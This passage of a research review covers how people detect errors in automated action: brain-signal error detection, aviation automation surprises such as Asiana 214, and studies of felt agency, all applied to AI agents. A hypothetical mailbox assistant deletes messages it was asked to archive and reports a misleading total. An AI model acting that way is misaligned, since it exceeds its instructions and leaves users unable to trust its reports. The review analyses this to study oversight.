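In 2017, a team from MIT and Boston University used EEG signals to let people correct a robot's choices as it worked (Robohub, 2017). Later systems learn from such signals. In one study covered by *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a robot had to learn which action went with each of a person's gestures, using the person's error-related potentials as a sign that it had chosen wrongly. The system detected these potentials with about 87% accuracy. The review found 13 relevant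 studies, all done in laboratories. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a six-hour experiment with ten people in which an interface used error signals to keep adapting to its user, improving decoding accuracy by about 20%.

### Undoing errors automatically

Implanted electrodes give a clearer recording. In *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2018) analysed recordings from two people who had used implants to select squares on a grid and type on an on-screen keyboard. The researchers could detect 70% to 85% of the wrong selections from brain activity alone, while misclassifying no more than 3% of the correct ones. They did the analysis afterwards, so nothing was undone while the participants typed.

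Whether such a system would help depends on how often errors occur:

share of alarms that are real = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of selections that are wrong, h is the proportion of errors detected and f is the proportion of correct selections that trigger a false alarm. The table applies the formula to 1,000 selections, with h at 80% and f at 3%, the highest false-alarm rate in the study.

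| | 100 wrong selections | 10 wrong selections |
|---|---|---|
| Errors undone | 80 | 8 |
| Correct selections undone | 27 | about 30 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 75% | 21% |
| Mistakes left after undoing | 47 | about 32 |

Automatic undo more than halves the number of mistakes with the clumsier interface but triples it with the better one. If a wrongly deleted letter is as bad as a wrongly typed one, automatic undo helps only when more than about 3.6% of selections are wrong. It would almost always help if the false-alarm rate were close to zero, the other end of the range that Even-Chen and colleagues found.

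False alarms do less harm when the system's response is gentler. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that slowed a cursor instead of undoing its movement. Four men with spinal cord injuries steered the cursor to targets using implants in the motor cortex. The researchers counted any moment when the cursor was moving away from the target as an error, and trained a program to recognise the accompanying brain activity. When the program detected an error, the cursor dropped to 30% of its decoded speed, which is the blending formula with a at 0.7 and a machine command of zero. The cursor kept some speed so that the user could still see what he was doing and correct it.

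Three of the men used the system live. It improved every measure of performance for one of them. Another, who had reached only about 37% of targets in earlier sessions, reached more with its help, though his cursor path was no straighter. The third already succeeded on nearly every trial and gained less. All three found the task easier, and the third said, "I felt I had better control of the cursor." The program also worked in a click-and-drag task and in a set of video-game tasks without further training, but it needed recalibrating every day.

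The brain activity began to change at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor went off course. Gontier and colleagues suggest that the men could see an error coming, because the activity just before an error resembled the activity during it. But in both periods, the recordings also contained less information about which way the cursor should go, so the program may partly have been detecting a poor command that was about to cause the error. The distinction hardly matters for a cursor, but it does for a delegated task, where the user sends no continuous command and the only useful signal would be her own recognition that something was wrong.

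### Errors with no clear moment

*Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* explains that an error-related potential appears when the user recognises a mismatch with what she expected. The system must also check for this signal at the right time. This is simple in a typing task because the relevant brain activity immediately follows the appearance of a letter. Milekovic (2013) noted that live error correction had until then worked only with interfaces that set the pace for the user.

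The cursor study shows that researchers have since overcome that restriction for continuous movement. But the men were watching the cursor constantly and knew exactly where it should go. A mistake by the program slowed the cursor briefly and did no lasting harm.

A long task gives a detector more chances to be wrong. If it checked a user's brain activity once a second for ten minutes, with the 3% false-alarm rate from the typing analysis, it would raise about 18 false alarms. An assistant that reversed a step each time would undo much correct work. The real rate could be higher, since the user's brain would also respond to a phone call or a surprising remark from someone in the room.

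If the assistant deletes its user's newsletters instead of archiving them while she makes dinner, she sees nothing that could produce an error signal. If she then reads "412 newsletters archived", the report matches her expectation, so her brain registers no mismatch.

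## Automation surprise: how pilots discover that the autopilot is doing something else

An airline pilot who switches on the autopilot also hands an action over to a machine, but has information that the user of a mailbox assistant may lack. The altimeter and airspeed indicator show what the aircraft is doing, and a separate display shows what the autopilot is set to do. Researchers can therefore study which of these instruments alerts pilots when the autopilot does something they didn't intend.

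An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do what the operator expected. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists questions pilots ask at such moments, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Most surprises do no harm. But a Flight Safety Foundation task force found that poor interaction between crews and automatic flight systems helped cause 20% of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997.

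### Flight modes

A flight mode is a rule that the automation follows until the pilot or the system changes it. In altitude hold mode, for example, the autopilot keeps the aircraft at a constant height. In vertical speed mode, it climbs or descends at a chosen number of feet per minute, and in heading select mode, it turns to a chosen compass direction. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, has its own modes. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, cites Boeing researchers who counted about 25 modes on a typical airliner.

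Pilots choose modes with buttons and knobs, but the system also changes some modes by itself. For example, when a climbing aircraft nears the altitude the pilot has selected, the autopilot switches to a mode that levels it off. The pilot's main display shows the current modes as abbreviations, and on the Boeing displays that Rosenkrans describes, a green box appears briefly when a mode changes.

Mode awareness means knowing what state an automated system is in and what it will do next. Without it, a pilot can make a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. Typing a password with caps lock on is an everyday example.

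### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the sequence below comes from its summary, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, and an NTSB investigator's presentation, *Operational Factors*.

1. *Input.* The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. But the altitude set on the control panel was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot flying didn't announce the new mode, and the monitoring pilot, who was probably busy with the flaps, didn't notice it, according to the full *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*.
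2. *Mode change.* The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This caused the autothrottle to switch to HOLD, a mode in which it doesn't control airspeed. Neither pilot noticed the change, and nor did a third pilot who was observing.
3. *Aircraft behaviour.* With the engines idling, the aircraft kept slowing down. At 500 feet above the airport, it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the right path.
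4. *Discovery.* At about 200 feet, the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. The monitoring pilot called out "speed" at 90 feet and added power, but by then the aircraft couldn't climb away.

At 500 feet, the airspeed had just fallen to 137 knots, the correct speed for the approach, so a pilot who compared the reading with the target would have found that they matched. The signs of trouble were the falling speed, the idle engines and the fast descent. A pilot who believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed would have had no reason to expect the plane to keep slowing.

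The crew also almost restored speed control by accident. Each pilot had a flight director, which displays steering guidance. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors would have returned the autothrottle to a mode that controlled airspeed. The crew switched each one off, but the two were never off at the same time. Some pilots knew this technique informally, but the 777 manuals didn't mention it.

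### Pilots notice the aircraft before the display

Woods and Sarter reviewed simulator studies, surveys and incident reports, and concluded that crews usually discover they have misunderstood the automation when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly, rather than from the displays that show the automation's state. For example, the aircraft may fly through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then, the crew may have little time to recover.

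For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly a one-hour route from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had experience flying the aircraft and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced faults and recorded what the pilots did and said.

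Before take-off, the researchers asked the 20 pilots how they would abort at 40 knots. The autothrottle is still increasing power at that speed, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, it will push them forward again. Sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. Their answer would have been right above 64 knots, when the autothrottle switches to a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. Only five pilots could name both of the main mode indications that should appear during the take-off run.

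Later, the researchers cut the simulated radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The signal's indicator disappeared from the display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display. The researchers observed this delay but didn't time it. They concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to warn people of a fault.

Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering new instructions, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But some pilots discovered gaps in their knowledge only because the exercise made them handle unusual situations. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

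Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, then tested whether newer automation had changed the problem. Pilots flew a realistic flight, rather than isolated tasks, in a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, one of the most highly automated airliners of the time. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, and Sarter and Woods found more opportunities for pilots to intervene too late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. They suggested this was because the A320's systems acted more independently and were more closely linked.

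### A wrong descent that pilots could see

*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) directly tested how long pilots take to notice a wrong mode, also using the A320 as its model. The experiment was based on a 1992 crash near Strasbourg in which the crew may have selected the wrong descent mode. On the original A320 control panel, pilots used the same knob to set a descent angle or a descent rate. The number "-32" could mean a gentle 3.2 degrees or a dangerous 3,200 feet per minute, and a small label showed which.

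Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator and told an experimenter, who acted as their co-pilot, which settings to enter. On the fourth approach, the experimenter secretly selected the descent rate mode instead of the angle mode. This is a seeded divergence, a mismatch that experimenters plant to see whether people catch it.

| Pilots | When they acted |
|---|---|
| 1 | Immediately |
| 1 | After descending about 1,500 feet |
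| 6 | After descending about 2,800 feet, when they were about 500 feet above the ground |
| 4 | Not before hitting the ground |

The only pilot who identified the wrong mode was the one who reacted immediately. Two others noticed the mode labels only after they had acted. The pilots said they had been watching the aircraft's speed, height and rate of descent.

All 12 pilots commented on the fast descent during the flight. Some asked for the speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, which responded to the symptom but left the mode unchanged. Many hesitated because they were confused, or because they thought the angle they had requested required such a steep descent. Pilots mentioned that, as a cross-check, the descent rate in feet per minute should be about five times the ground speed in knots. At 140 knots, that would be 700 feet per minute, less than a quarter of 3,200. The pilots had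 noticed something odd but hadn't concluded that the automation was doing the wrong thing. Similarly, in the choice-blindness experiments, some people who received the wrong picture assumed that they had pressed the wrong key.

The experiment probably made detection harder than it would be in a real cockpit. None of the pilots had flown an A320, and the transparent display they looked through to find the runway didn't show the modes. The experimenters had also misled them about the purpose of the test. A real co-pilot might have caught the mistake.

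### Evidence from real flights

In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) studied ordinary flights by searching airline crews' 2012 reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of incidents that pilots and others report. Of 558 reports that mentioned automation, 234 described an automation surprise.

In 149 of these (64%), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. In another 21, the crew noticed the controls behaving unexpectedly before the aircraft had moved far off course. Only ten crews were surprised by a mode change itself. This fits Woods and Sarter's conclusion, but these counts don't measure how often mode displays work, because a pilot who spots a wrong mode on the display and corrects it may not think it worth reporting.

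Pilots were the first to detect the problem in 78% of cases, while air traffic controllers detected it before them or at the same time in 20%. When aircraft went off course, controllers noticed before the pilots in 63% of cases and at the same time in another 6%. Rosenkrans describes a report from the captain of a Boeing 737 that hit turbulence from another aircraft during a turn. The autopilot dropped out of heading select mode, and the plane ended up about 70 degrees off course. Neither pilot realised that they had turned too far until a controller corrected them.

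Many of the surprises involved no malfunction. Trippe and Mauro identified the trigger for 213 of them, and in 66% of those it was something the pilots had done. About half of those pilots had been trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. In many cases, the automation carried out what the crew had entered, but the crew had entered something they didn't intend.

Even when pilots look at the mode display, they may not take in what it shows. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) cites several studies, including an eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, as evidence that this "looking-but-not-seeing" can precede an automation surprise. Rosenkrans quotes Boeing research in which pilots missed 30% to 40% of mode changes despite the green box, but does not explain how Boeing measured this.

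### Why seeing the mode may not be enough

A pilot who reads the mode correctly must also know what the aircraft will do in that mode. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had surprised a crew. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. The table gives the share of pilots whose explanations of an event were all acceptable.

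| What happened | Why | Pilots who explained it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft overshot the line to the runway | The turn was too sharp for the autopilot's limits | 83% |
| The aircraft kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | The autopilot had already begun levelling off and ignored the new setting | 49% |
| The aircraft didn't turn after take-off | It was still below the height at which the autopilot accepts a turn | 48% |
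| The aircraft flew straight on after a change of runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route | 29% |
| The aircraft missed a height limit on a correctly programmed descent | Its speed, height and position made the limit unreachable | 21% |

The study's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots, not percentages. Pilots did best when the automation's problem was one they would also have faced flying by hand. They did worst when the answer depended on flight computer calculations they couldn't see.

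Rank, years of flying and flight hours did not predict how well pilots did on the questionnaire, although captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and first officers 2,418. Routine flights may teach pilots little about unusual situations, and weak feedback can leave them unaware that they have misunderstood something. But the questionnaire tested pilots' explanations, and a pilot who can't explain a surprise may still recover from it safely.

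### Reliable automation and rare failures

People who supervise a system without controlling it can lose track of its state, and may then be slow to notice a fault or take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A research consortium quoted in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* notes that pilots sometimes struggle to switch quickly from monitoring very reliable systems to flying by hand.

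Automation can hide a growing problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot may keep the aircraft level by making larger and larger corrections. Woods and Sarter point out that a human co-pilot would probably mention the extra effort, but the autopilot may give no sign of it until reaching its limit. The crew then has to take over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to control. Rosenkrans notes that US guidance now suggests an alert before that point, an idea some specialists call "bark before bite".

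Lack of practice adds to the problem. Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB's investigator concluded that the pilot flying was experienced but lacked critical manual flying skills.

A warning sign is also harder to believe when surprises are rare. The Dutch pilots in De Boer and Dekker's survey had about three automation surprises a year. They typically made 28 flights a month, so that is about one surprise in every 112 flights. De Boer and Dekker estimated that each pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years, or once in about 1,000 flights.

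The alarm formula from the automatic undo system shows why this matters. Suppose a pilot gets a sense that something is wrong on 80% of flights with a real problem, and on 3% of flights without one. Those two percentages are invented, but they show how the value of a suspicion falls as problems become rarer:

| How often a real problem occurs | Chance that a suspicion is right |
|---|---|
| 1 flight in 10 | 75% |
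| 1 flight in 112 | 19% |
| 1 flight in 1,000 | 3% |

When automation is very reliable, a pilot who dismisses an odd reading will usually be right. Dismissing it is still dangerous if the rare real problem is serious and checking takes only a few seconds. But pilots who are nearly always right to dismiss a suspicion may make a habit of not checking.

### Complacency or weak feedback

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that such habits are central to why people miss automation failures. In their 2010 model, as De Boer and Dekker summarise it, an operator becomes complacent when a system keeps working, because nothing contradicts her trust in it. She then pays less attention to information that could reveal a fault, or looks at it without taking it in. The remedy is to make operators more resistant to complacency, for example through training.

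Woods, Sarter and Dekker attribute automation surprises to poor coordination between people and machines. Woods and Sarter find that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without having just been given a command, the operator doesn't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They recommend simpler modes, better training, and displays that highlight changes, show what should happen next and let pilots spot anything abnormal at a glance. A moving map already does this for the route by showing pilots where the aircraft is about to turn.

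The two explanations imply different answers to whether pilots should check more. Rosenkrans reports that a US airline association recommended that pilots deliberately scan the mode display. Woods and Sarter reply that telling pilots to look more closely is generally ineffective when a lot is changing around them. In their 1993 study, some pilots missed the lost signal while looking at the right display, which supports their view. But De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that the complacency model can also explain such misses, as a form of biased attention.

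De Boer and Dekker tried to test the complacency model against a "sensemaking" model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field. In the sensemaking model, which is closer to Woods and Sarter's view, pilots keep their understanding of a situation until it differs too much from what they observe. De Boer and Dekker surveyed 200 airline pilots, of whom 180 described their most recent automation surprise.

| Question | Complacency model predicts | Sensemaking model predicts | Pilots' answers |
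|---|---|---|---|
| Did it reduce your trust in the system? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% no change, 9% a large reduction |
| How did you discover it? | Through an alert or a colleague | By yourself | 89% by themselves, 7% alert, 5% colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust or poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% malfunction, 24% wrong input, 19% lack of knowledge |

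The evidence for the sensemaking model is weaker than De Boer and Dekker suggest when they conclude that all three results favour it. The survey asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which made them more likely to recall surprises they had discovered themselves. This may explain why air traffic control discovered none of the surprises in the survey but a substantial share of those in the incident reports. Unchanged trust might also have another explanation, since a pilot who realises that she entered the wrong altitude has no reason to trust the autopilot less.

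The results on causes depend heavily on interpretation. De Boer and Dekker treated "system malfunction" as a sign that pilots had misunderstood the system, because aircraft systems rarely fail. They reported too much trust as 12% of answers (38 of the 315 reasons pilots gave), but it is 21% as a share of the 180 surprises. Complacent pilots may not recognise their complacency, so a survey could miss much of it.

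The Asiana crash fits both explanations. The NTSB attributed the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed partly to their reliance on automation, but also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the system inadequately. Its acting chairman, quoted by AOPA, a US pilots' association, said that the crew "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand". Someone who misunderstands a system can trust it too much without being careless, so remedies for the two problems can complement each other. Training alone is unlikely to be enough, because the Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *OUFPMS Report* (2013), produced for the US aviation regulator and quoted by De Boer and Dekker, found that training had not completely eliminated such errors.

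### What carries over to AI agents

Woods and Sarter's three conditions could all apply to someone using an AI agent, although this is an inference from aviation. In the mailbox example, the assistant's switch from moving messages to deleting them resembles the change to HOLD, because the user hadn't requested it and might not notice it. The assistant acted without a new command, and the user didn't know it might do this. If it reported only that the task was complete, its feedback was also weak.

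Users can't learn an AI agent's behaviour from a manual in the way that pilots can learn an aircraft's modes. The modes are complicated, but engineers can list them and describe what each one does. Trippe and Mauro recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, where it gets its information and targets, and what it does when it reaches a target. An AI agent has no comparable fixed set of modes, and may carry out the same request differently on another day. Its users may therefore depend even more on good feedback while it works.

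Most users also lack a pilot's training, a colleague whose job is to monitor the task, and an air traffic controller watching from outside. But they can often pause an agent and check its work for as long as they like, which a pilot 200 feet above the ground can't do. Together, these differences could make an agent's mistakes either harder or easier to notice, so researchers have to measure directly how often users miss them.

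Pilots get their most dependable warning from the aircraft's own behaviour, and a task delegated to an AI assistant may have no equivalent. When an aircraft flies through its assigned altitude, the altimeter shows it within seconds, whichever mode the crew believes the autopilot is in. If an assistant mistakenly deletes old receipts while tidying a mailbox, the mailbox may look just like one that was tidied correctly.

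## Agency when a person gives an instruction and a machine acts

A pilot who hands more of the flight to an autopilot may feel less in control. Researchers have tested this by letting a computer take over a task in stages. Others have studied people who give orders to other people, and a 2026 study combined the two approaches by having people give orders to a computer. Many of these experiments rely on intentional binding, so the doubts about what it measures apply here too.

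### When a computer does part of the task

Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, asked 24 people to move a mouse pointer to one of two targets while a program pulled the pointer towards the nearest target. Hitting the target caused a beep up to 700 milliseconds later, and participants estimated the delay. The table gives the average estimate minus the actual delay. A lower number suggests a stronger sense of agency.

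| Help from the program | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

Binding weakened clearly only between mild and medium help. It was no weaker at the highest level than with medium help, even though the pointer then went on to the target if the person stopped moving the mouse. Participants' comments suggest that they had noticed even the mild help, so being aware of it didn't weaken binding. Coyle and colleagues propose that a computer may be able to help people up to a tipping point without reducing their sense of agency. The evidence for a tipping point is modest, because the estimates varied widely and the overall difference between the four levels only just reached statistical significance.

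Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, found a steadier decline. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft blocked its path, the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out. Between 0.75 and 2.25 seconds later, a message showed whether the conflict was resolved.

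| Level of automation | Chose the heading | Set the heading | Pressed the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Highest | Computer | Computer | Computer |

With each added level of automation, people estimated a longer interval before the message and gave lower ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre. They pressed the same button at the first three levels, so the differences between those levels must have come from what they did beforehand. This fits research cited by Pagliari and colleagues, in which people felt more agency when they had more options to choose from. If the same applies to AI agents, a user who only clicks "approve" on a finished plan will feel less agency over the result than one who helped make the plan.

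Automation doesn't always reduce felt control, however. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) ran two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar, while a program secretly reduced their errors by a fixed proportion, a:

displayed error = (1 − a) × the person's own error

With *a* set to 0.9, someone who was 100 pixels off would see the cursor only 10 pixels off. After each trial, participants rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7.

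| Errors removed by the program | Felt control compared with no help |
|---|---|
| 33% | Higher |
| 66% to 90% | No clear difference |
| 95% and 100% | Lower |

Participants thought they performed better at every level of help. As in the steering experiment with hidden help, they seem to have taken credit for good results until the help became too great. In Berberian and colleagues' study, the computer took over decisions from participants, while the joystick users kept moving throughout because the cursor vanished if they stopped for more than a second.

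Ueda and colleagues also tested a program that made people's errors larger. When it enlarged them by a third, participants thought they had performed worse but didn't clearly feel less in control. They may have blamed their own tracking. They clearly felt less in control only when the program enlarged the errors by two-thirds.

Ueda and colleagues suggest that people might still feel in control at even higher levels of automation when results are hard to predict, as when steering a tanker that responds slowly to its helm. An AI agent's work is also slow and hard to predict, but its user usually does nothing while it runs, so it is unclear whether she would still feel in control.

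### When another person carries out the order

An order to another person is closer to an instruction to an AI agent, because somebody else performs the whole action. Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, tested pairs of volunteers, with one as leader and the other as follower. In their second experiment, each trial had four events:

1. The leader pressed a key whenever she liked.
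2. A tone sounded 100 to 600 milliseconds later.
3. The follower heard the tone and pressed her own key as fast as she could.
4. A different tone sounded after another 100 to 600 milliseconds.

Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the gap between the leader's key press and the first tone, and for the gap between that tone and the follower's key press. The second result suggests that leaders felt some agency over the follower's action. The two groups' estimates didn't clearly differ for the gap between the follower's key press and the final tone.

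Leaders may have felt no agency over the final tone because they knew the follower had caused it. But the tone also came later than the other events, and several things had happened in between, so Pfister and colleagues couldn't isolate the reason.

Those leaders could choose only when to start, but in *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) let the person in charge choose the action itself. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and "victim". The agent pressed one of two keys. One gave the victim a painful electric shock and the other did nothing, but a tone followed both. Sometimes the agent chose the key while the commander watched, and sometimes the commander chose and the agent had to obey. The agent earned five cents for each shock she delivered, and the commander earned the same for each shock she ordered.

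In the first experiment, with 35 people in the analysis, the commander and the agent each estimated the time between the agent's key press and the tone. Participants later rated how responsible they had felt in each role.

| Role | Average interval estimate | Rated responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent following orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander giving orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
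| Commander only watching | 475 ms | – |

Commanders showed no more binding when they gave the orders than when they only watched, although they said they felt highly responsible. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders may have reported responsibility because they knew they ought to feel it. The researchers also point out that when someone gives an order, one person chooses the action and another carries it out. On this view, commanders lacked the signals from their own movements that normally support the feeling of agency.

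In a second experiment, with 31 people, commanders gave orders by pressing a key, which displayed the order on the agent's screen. They judged the time from their key press to the tone. In one condition, the computer replaced their choice with a random order, so the displayed order was wrong about half the time. This made no clear difference to binding, but rated responsibility fell from 90% to 64%.

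Of the conditions in these studies, this one comes closest to an assistant that doesn't follow instructions. It suggests that binding can stay the same even when commands often have the wrong effect. But the researchers had told commanders about the random orders, and a display of their earnings showed whether a shock had occurred. The lower ratings therefore show that people took a known problem into account, but not whether they would have noticed it on their own.

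### When the partner is a computer

Working with a computer may feel different from working with a person. In *Sense of agency in joint action* (2011), Obhi and Hall had participants press a key alongside either a person behind a curtain or a computer. A tone always followed the participant's own key press by 200 milliseconds, and a coloured signal then indicated whose action had supposedly caused it. Participants showed binding with a human partner whichever colour appeared, but never with a computer, even when they judged that they had caused the tone.

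In a companion paper on pairs of people, Obhi and Hall (2011) suggest that human partners automatically form a shared "we" identity. This is consistent with a 2019 study by Sahaï and colleagues, cited by Le et al. (2026), in which people felt agency over a human partner's actions but not over a computer's.

However, *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding did not differ overall whether people acted alone, with a computer or with another person. Both partners moved the same cursor, and participants could feel resistance when their movements differed from their partner's. The researchers think binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the sensory results of a movement, which would make the type of partner less important. An AI agent working through a mailbox gives its user no such physical feedback.

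Ratings of responsibility follow a different pattern. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) repeated the shock task with 48 people, who ordered either a human or a simple robot to press the button. Participants felt more responsible when commanding the robot (86%) than when commanding the human (76%), and less responsible when they only passed on the experimenter's orders to a human (56%). Their interval estimates didn't differ between the three conditions.

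In the robot study, the commander made the whole decision. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports an experiment in which 300 people read about legal decisions where AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, average ratings of human responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of human control fell from 5.07 to 3.94 and then 3.32. The scenarios stated how much authority the human had, so some of this decline reflects what people had read. Together, the two studies suggest that people keep responsibility when a machine only carries out their orders, but share it when the machine also helps to decide, as an AI agent sometimes does.

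### The 2026 instruction study

In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) ran two online studies that adapted the leader and follower experiment by replacing the follower with a computer.

In the first, the participant pressed a key, which caused a beep. After the beep, a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved in that direction. In the specific condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

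In their second study, Didion and colleagues simplified the task and gave it a purpose. A ghost in a game moved left or right, winning or losing ten points. They removed the beep, so the voice responded directly to the key press. Participants again gave either a specific command with an arrow key or a general one with the space bar.

The table shows how their estimates differed from the actual intervals, after the researchers had adjusted for the length of each interval.

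| Interval judged | Study 1 (35 people) | Study 2 (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to beep | Below zero | No beep |
| Beep to spoken word | Close to zero | No beep |
| Key press to spoken word | Not measured | −42 ms |
| Spoken word to movement | Above zero | +31 ms (not significant) |

In the first study, the error moved from negative to zero to positive along the chain of events. In the second, people showed binding for the computer's spoken response but not for the ghost's movement. The type of command had no clear effect on binding in either study. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's immediate response but not over the final outcome.

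The adjustment complicates that conclusion. People underestimated long intervals more than short ones, so the researchers used a regression to remove the effect of length and analysed the remaining errors. In an ordinary regression, these errors average zero across all the data, so if they are below zero for one interval, they must be above zero for another. The results therefore show stronger binding for the computer's response than for the outcome, but not that the outcome produced none. In the first study, the unadjusted errors had a similar pattern.

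The intervals also differ because the one before the computer's response began with the participant's own key press, while the one before the final movement began and ended with something the computer did. As in earlier binding studies, the physical act of pressing the key may explain some of the difference in how people judged the intervals. The studies didn't ask people to judge the whole interval from their key press to the final movement, or include a group who only watched.

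People's judgements were different. In the second study, Didion and colleagues asked participants after every 18 trials to rate from 0 to 4 how much they felt they had caused the ghost's last movement. Ratings were mostly high when participants had chosen the direction and low when the computer had chosen it. With the space bar, ratings were low whether participants won or lost points, so success doesn't explain the difference.

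These judgements were accurate, since only the arrow keys gave participants control over the direction. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers encourage users to stop and think about their responsibility, because users may not feel agency automatically. They didn't test a design that does this.

### Feeling little agency and missing an error

Didion and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to personal agents, because the tasks were simple. The whole sequence took at most about two seconds in the first study and 1.3 in the second, far less than a typical AI agent's task. The computer also carried out every specific command, and the researchers introduced no mismatches for participants to find. The study is therefore evidence of weak felt agency, but it did not measure how well people detect errors.

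A person can easily notice that an action doesn't match her instruction without feeling that she is performing the action. A taxi passenger who asks the driver to turn left doesn't feel that she is steering, but she will probably notice if the car turns right. Players would probably also have noticed if they had pressed the left arrow and the ghost had gone right. The opposite can also happen, as when the students in the steering experiment felt more in control while the program ignored many of their commands.

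A weak sense of agency might still make errors harder to catch, as Pagliari and colleagues suspect it does for operators. This could happen if people pay less attention to results that don't feel like their own. To test this, researchers would need to measure agency and error detection in the same task, with a computer that sometimes doesn't do what the person asked. Coyle and colleagues proposed studying such mistakes in 2012. They had designed their pointing task so that the computer would almost never misidentify the target a person wanted.

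### Why an instruction gives a vague prediction

Another reason to expect trouble with AI agents, inferred from the comparator model, is that an instruction usually gives a much less precise prediction than a motor command. This can't explain Didion and colleagues' results, because a player who pressed the left arrow knew exactly where the ghost should go, whereas most requests to an AI agent leave far more open.

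A reach for a cup has a fairly exact expected result. When a user asks an assistant to archive newsletters more than a year old, many different results would satisfy her. Suppose her mailbox contains 390 messages that are clearly old newsletters and 30 borderline ones, such as product updates, and she doesn't mind what happens to the borderline ones. The assistant could archive any combination of those 30, which makes 2³⁰, or more than a billion, acceptable mailboxes. Any total from 390 to 420 would seem right to her. These two invented results would therefore look the same in a report that gave only the total:

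| Messages archived | Correct result | Faulty result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear newsletters | 390 | 390 |
| Borderline messages | 22 | 12 |
| Shop receipts | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 412 | 412 |

She also doesn't know which steps the assistant will take, so she has no reason to expect that the mail service will refuse a batch or that the assistant will delete it instead. Pfister and colleagues note that even another person's simple response is less predictable than a physical effect, both in when it comes and in whether it comes at all. With many steps, the uncertainty about timing adds up. If the steps vary independently and by similar amounts:

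spread of the total time = √(number of steps) × spread of one step

Suppose the assistant takes 25 steps, and the time for each varies by about 4 seconds. The spread for the whole task is then √25 × 4 = 20 seconds. If the refused batch adds 15 seconds, the delay is 3.75 times the spread of a single step but only 0.75 times the spread of the whole task. With a threshold of 2, the delay would stand out to someone who was watching that step and knew how long it usually took, but someone waiting for the final result would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

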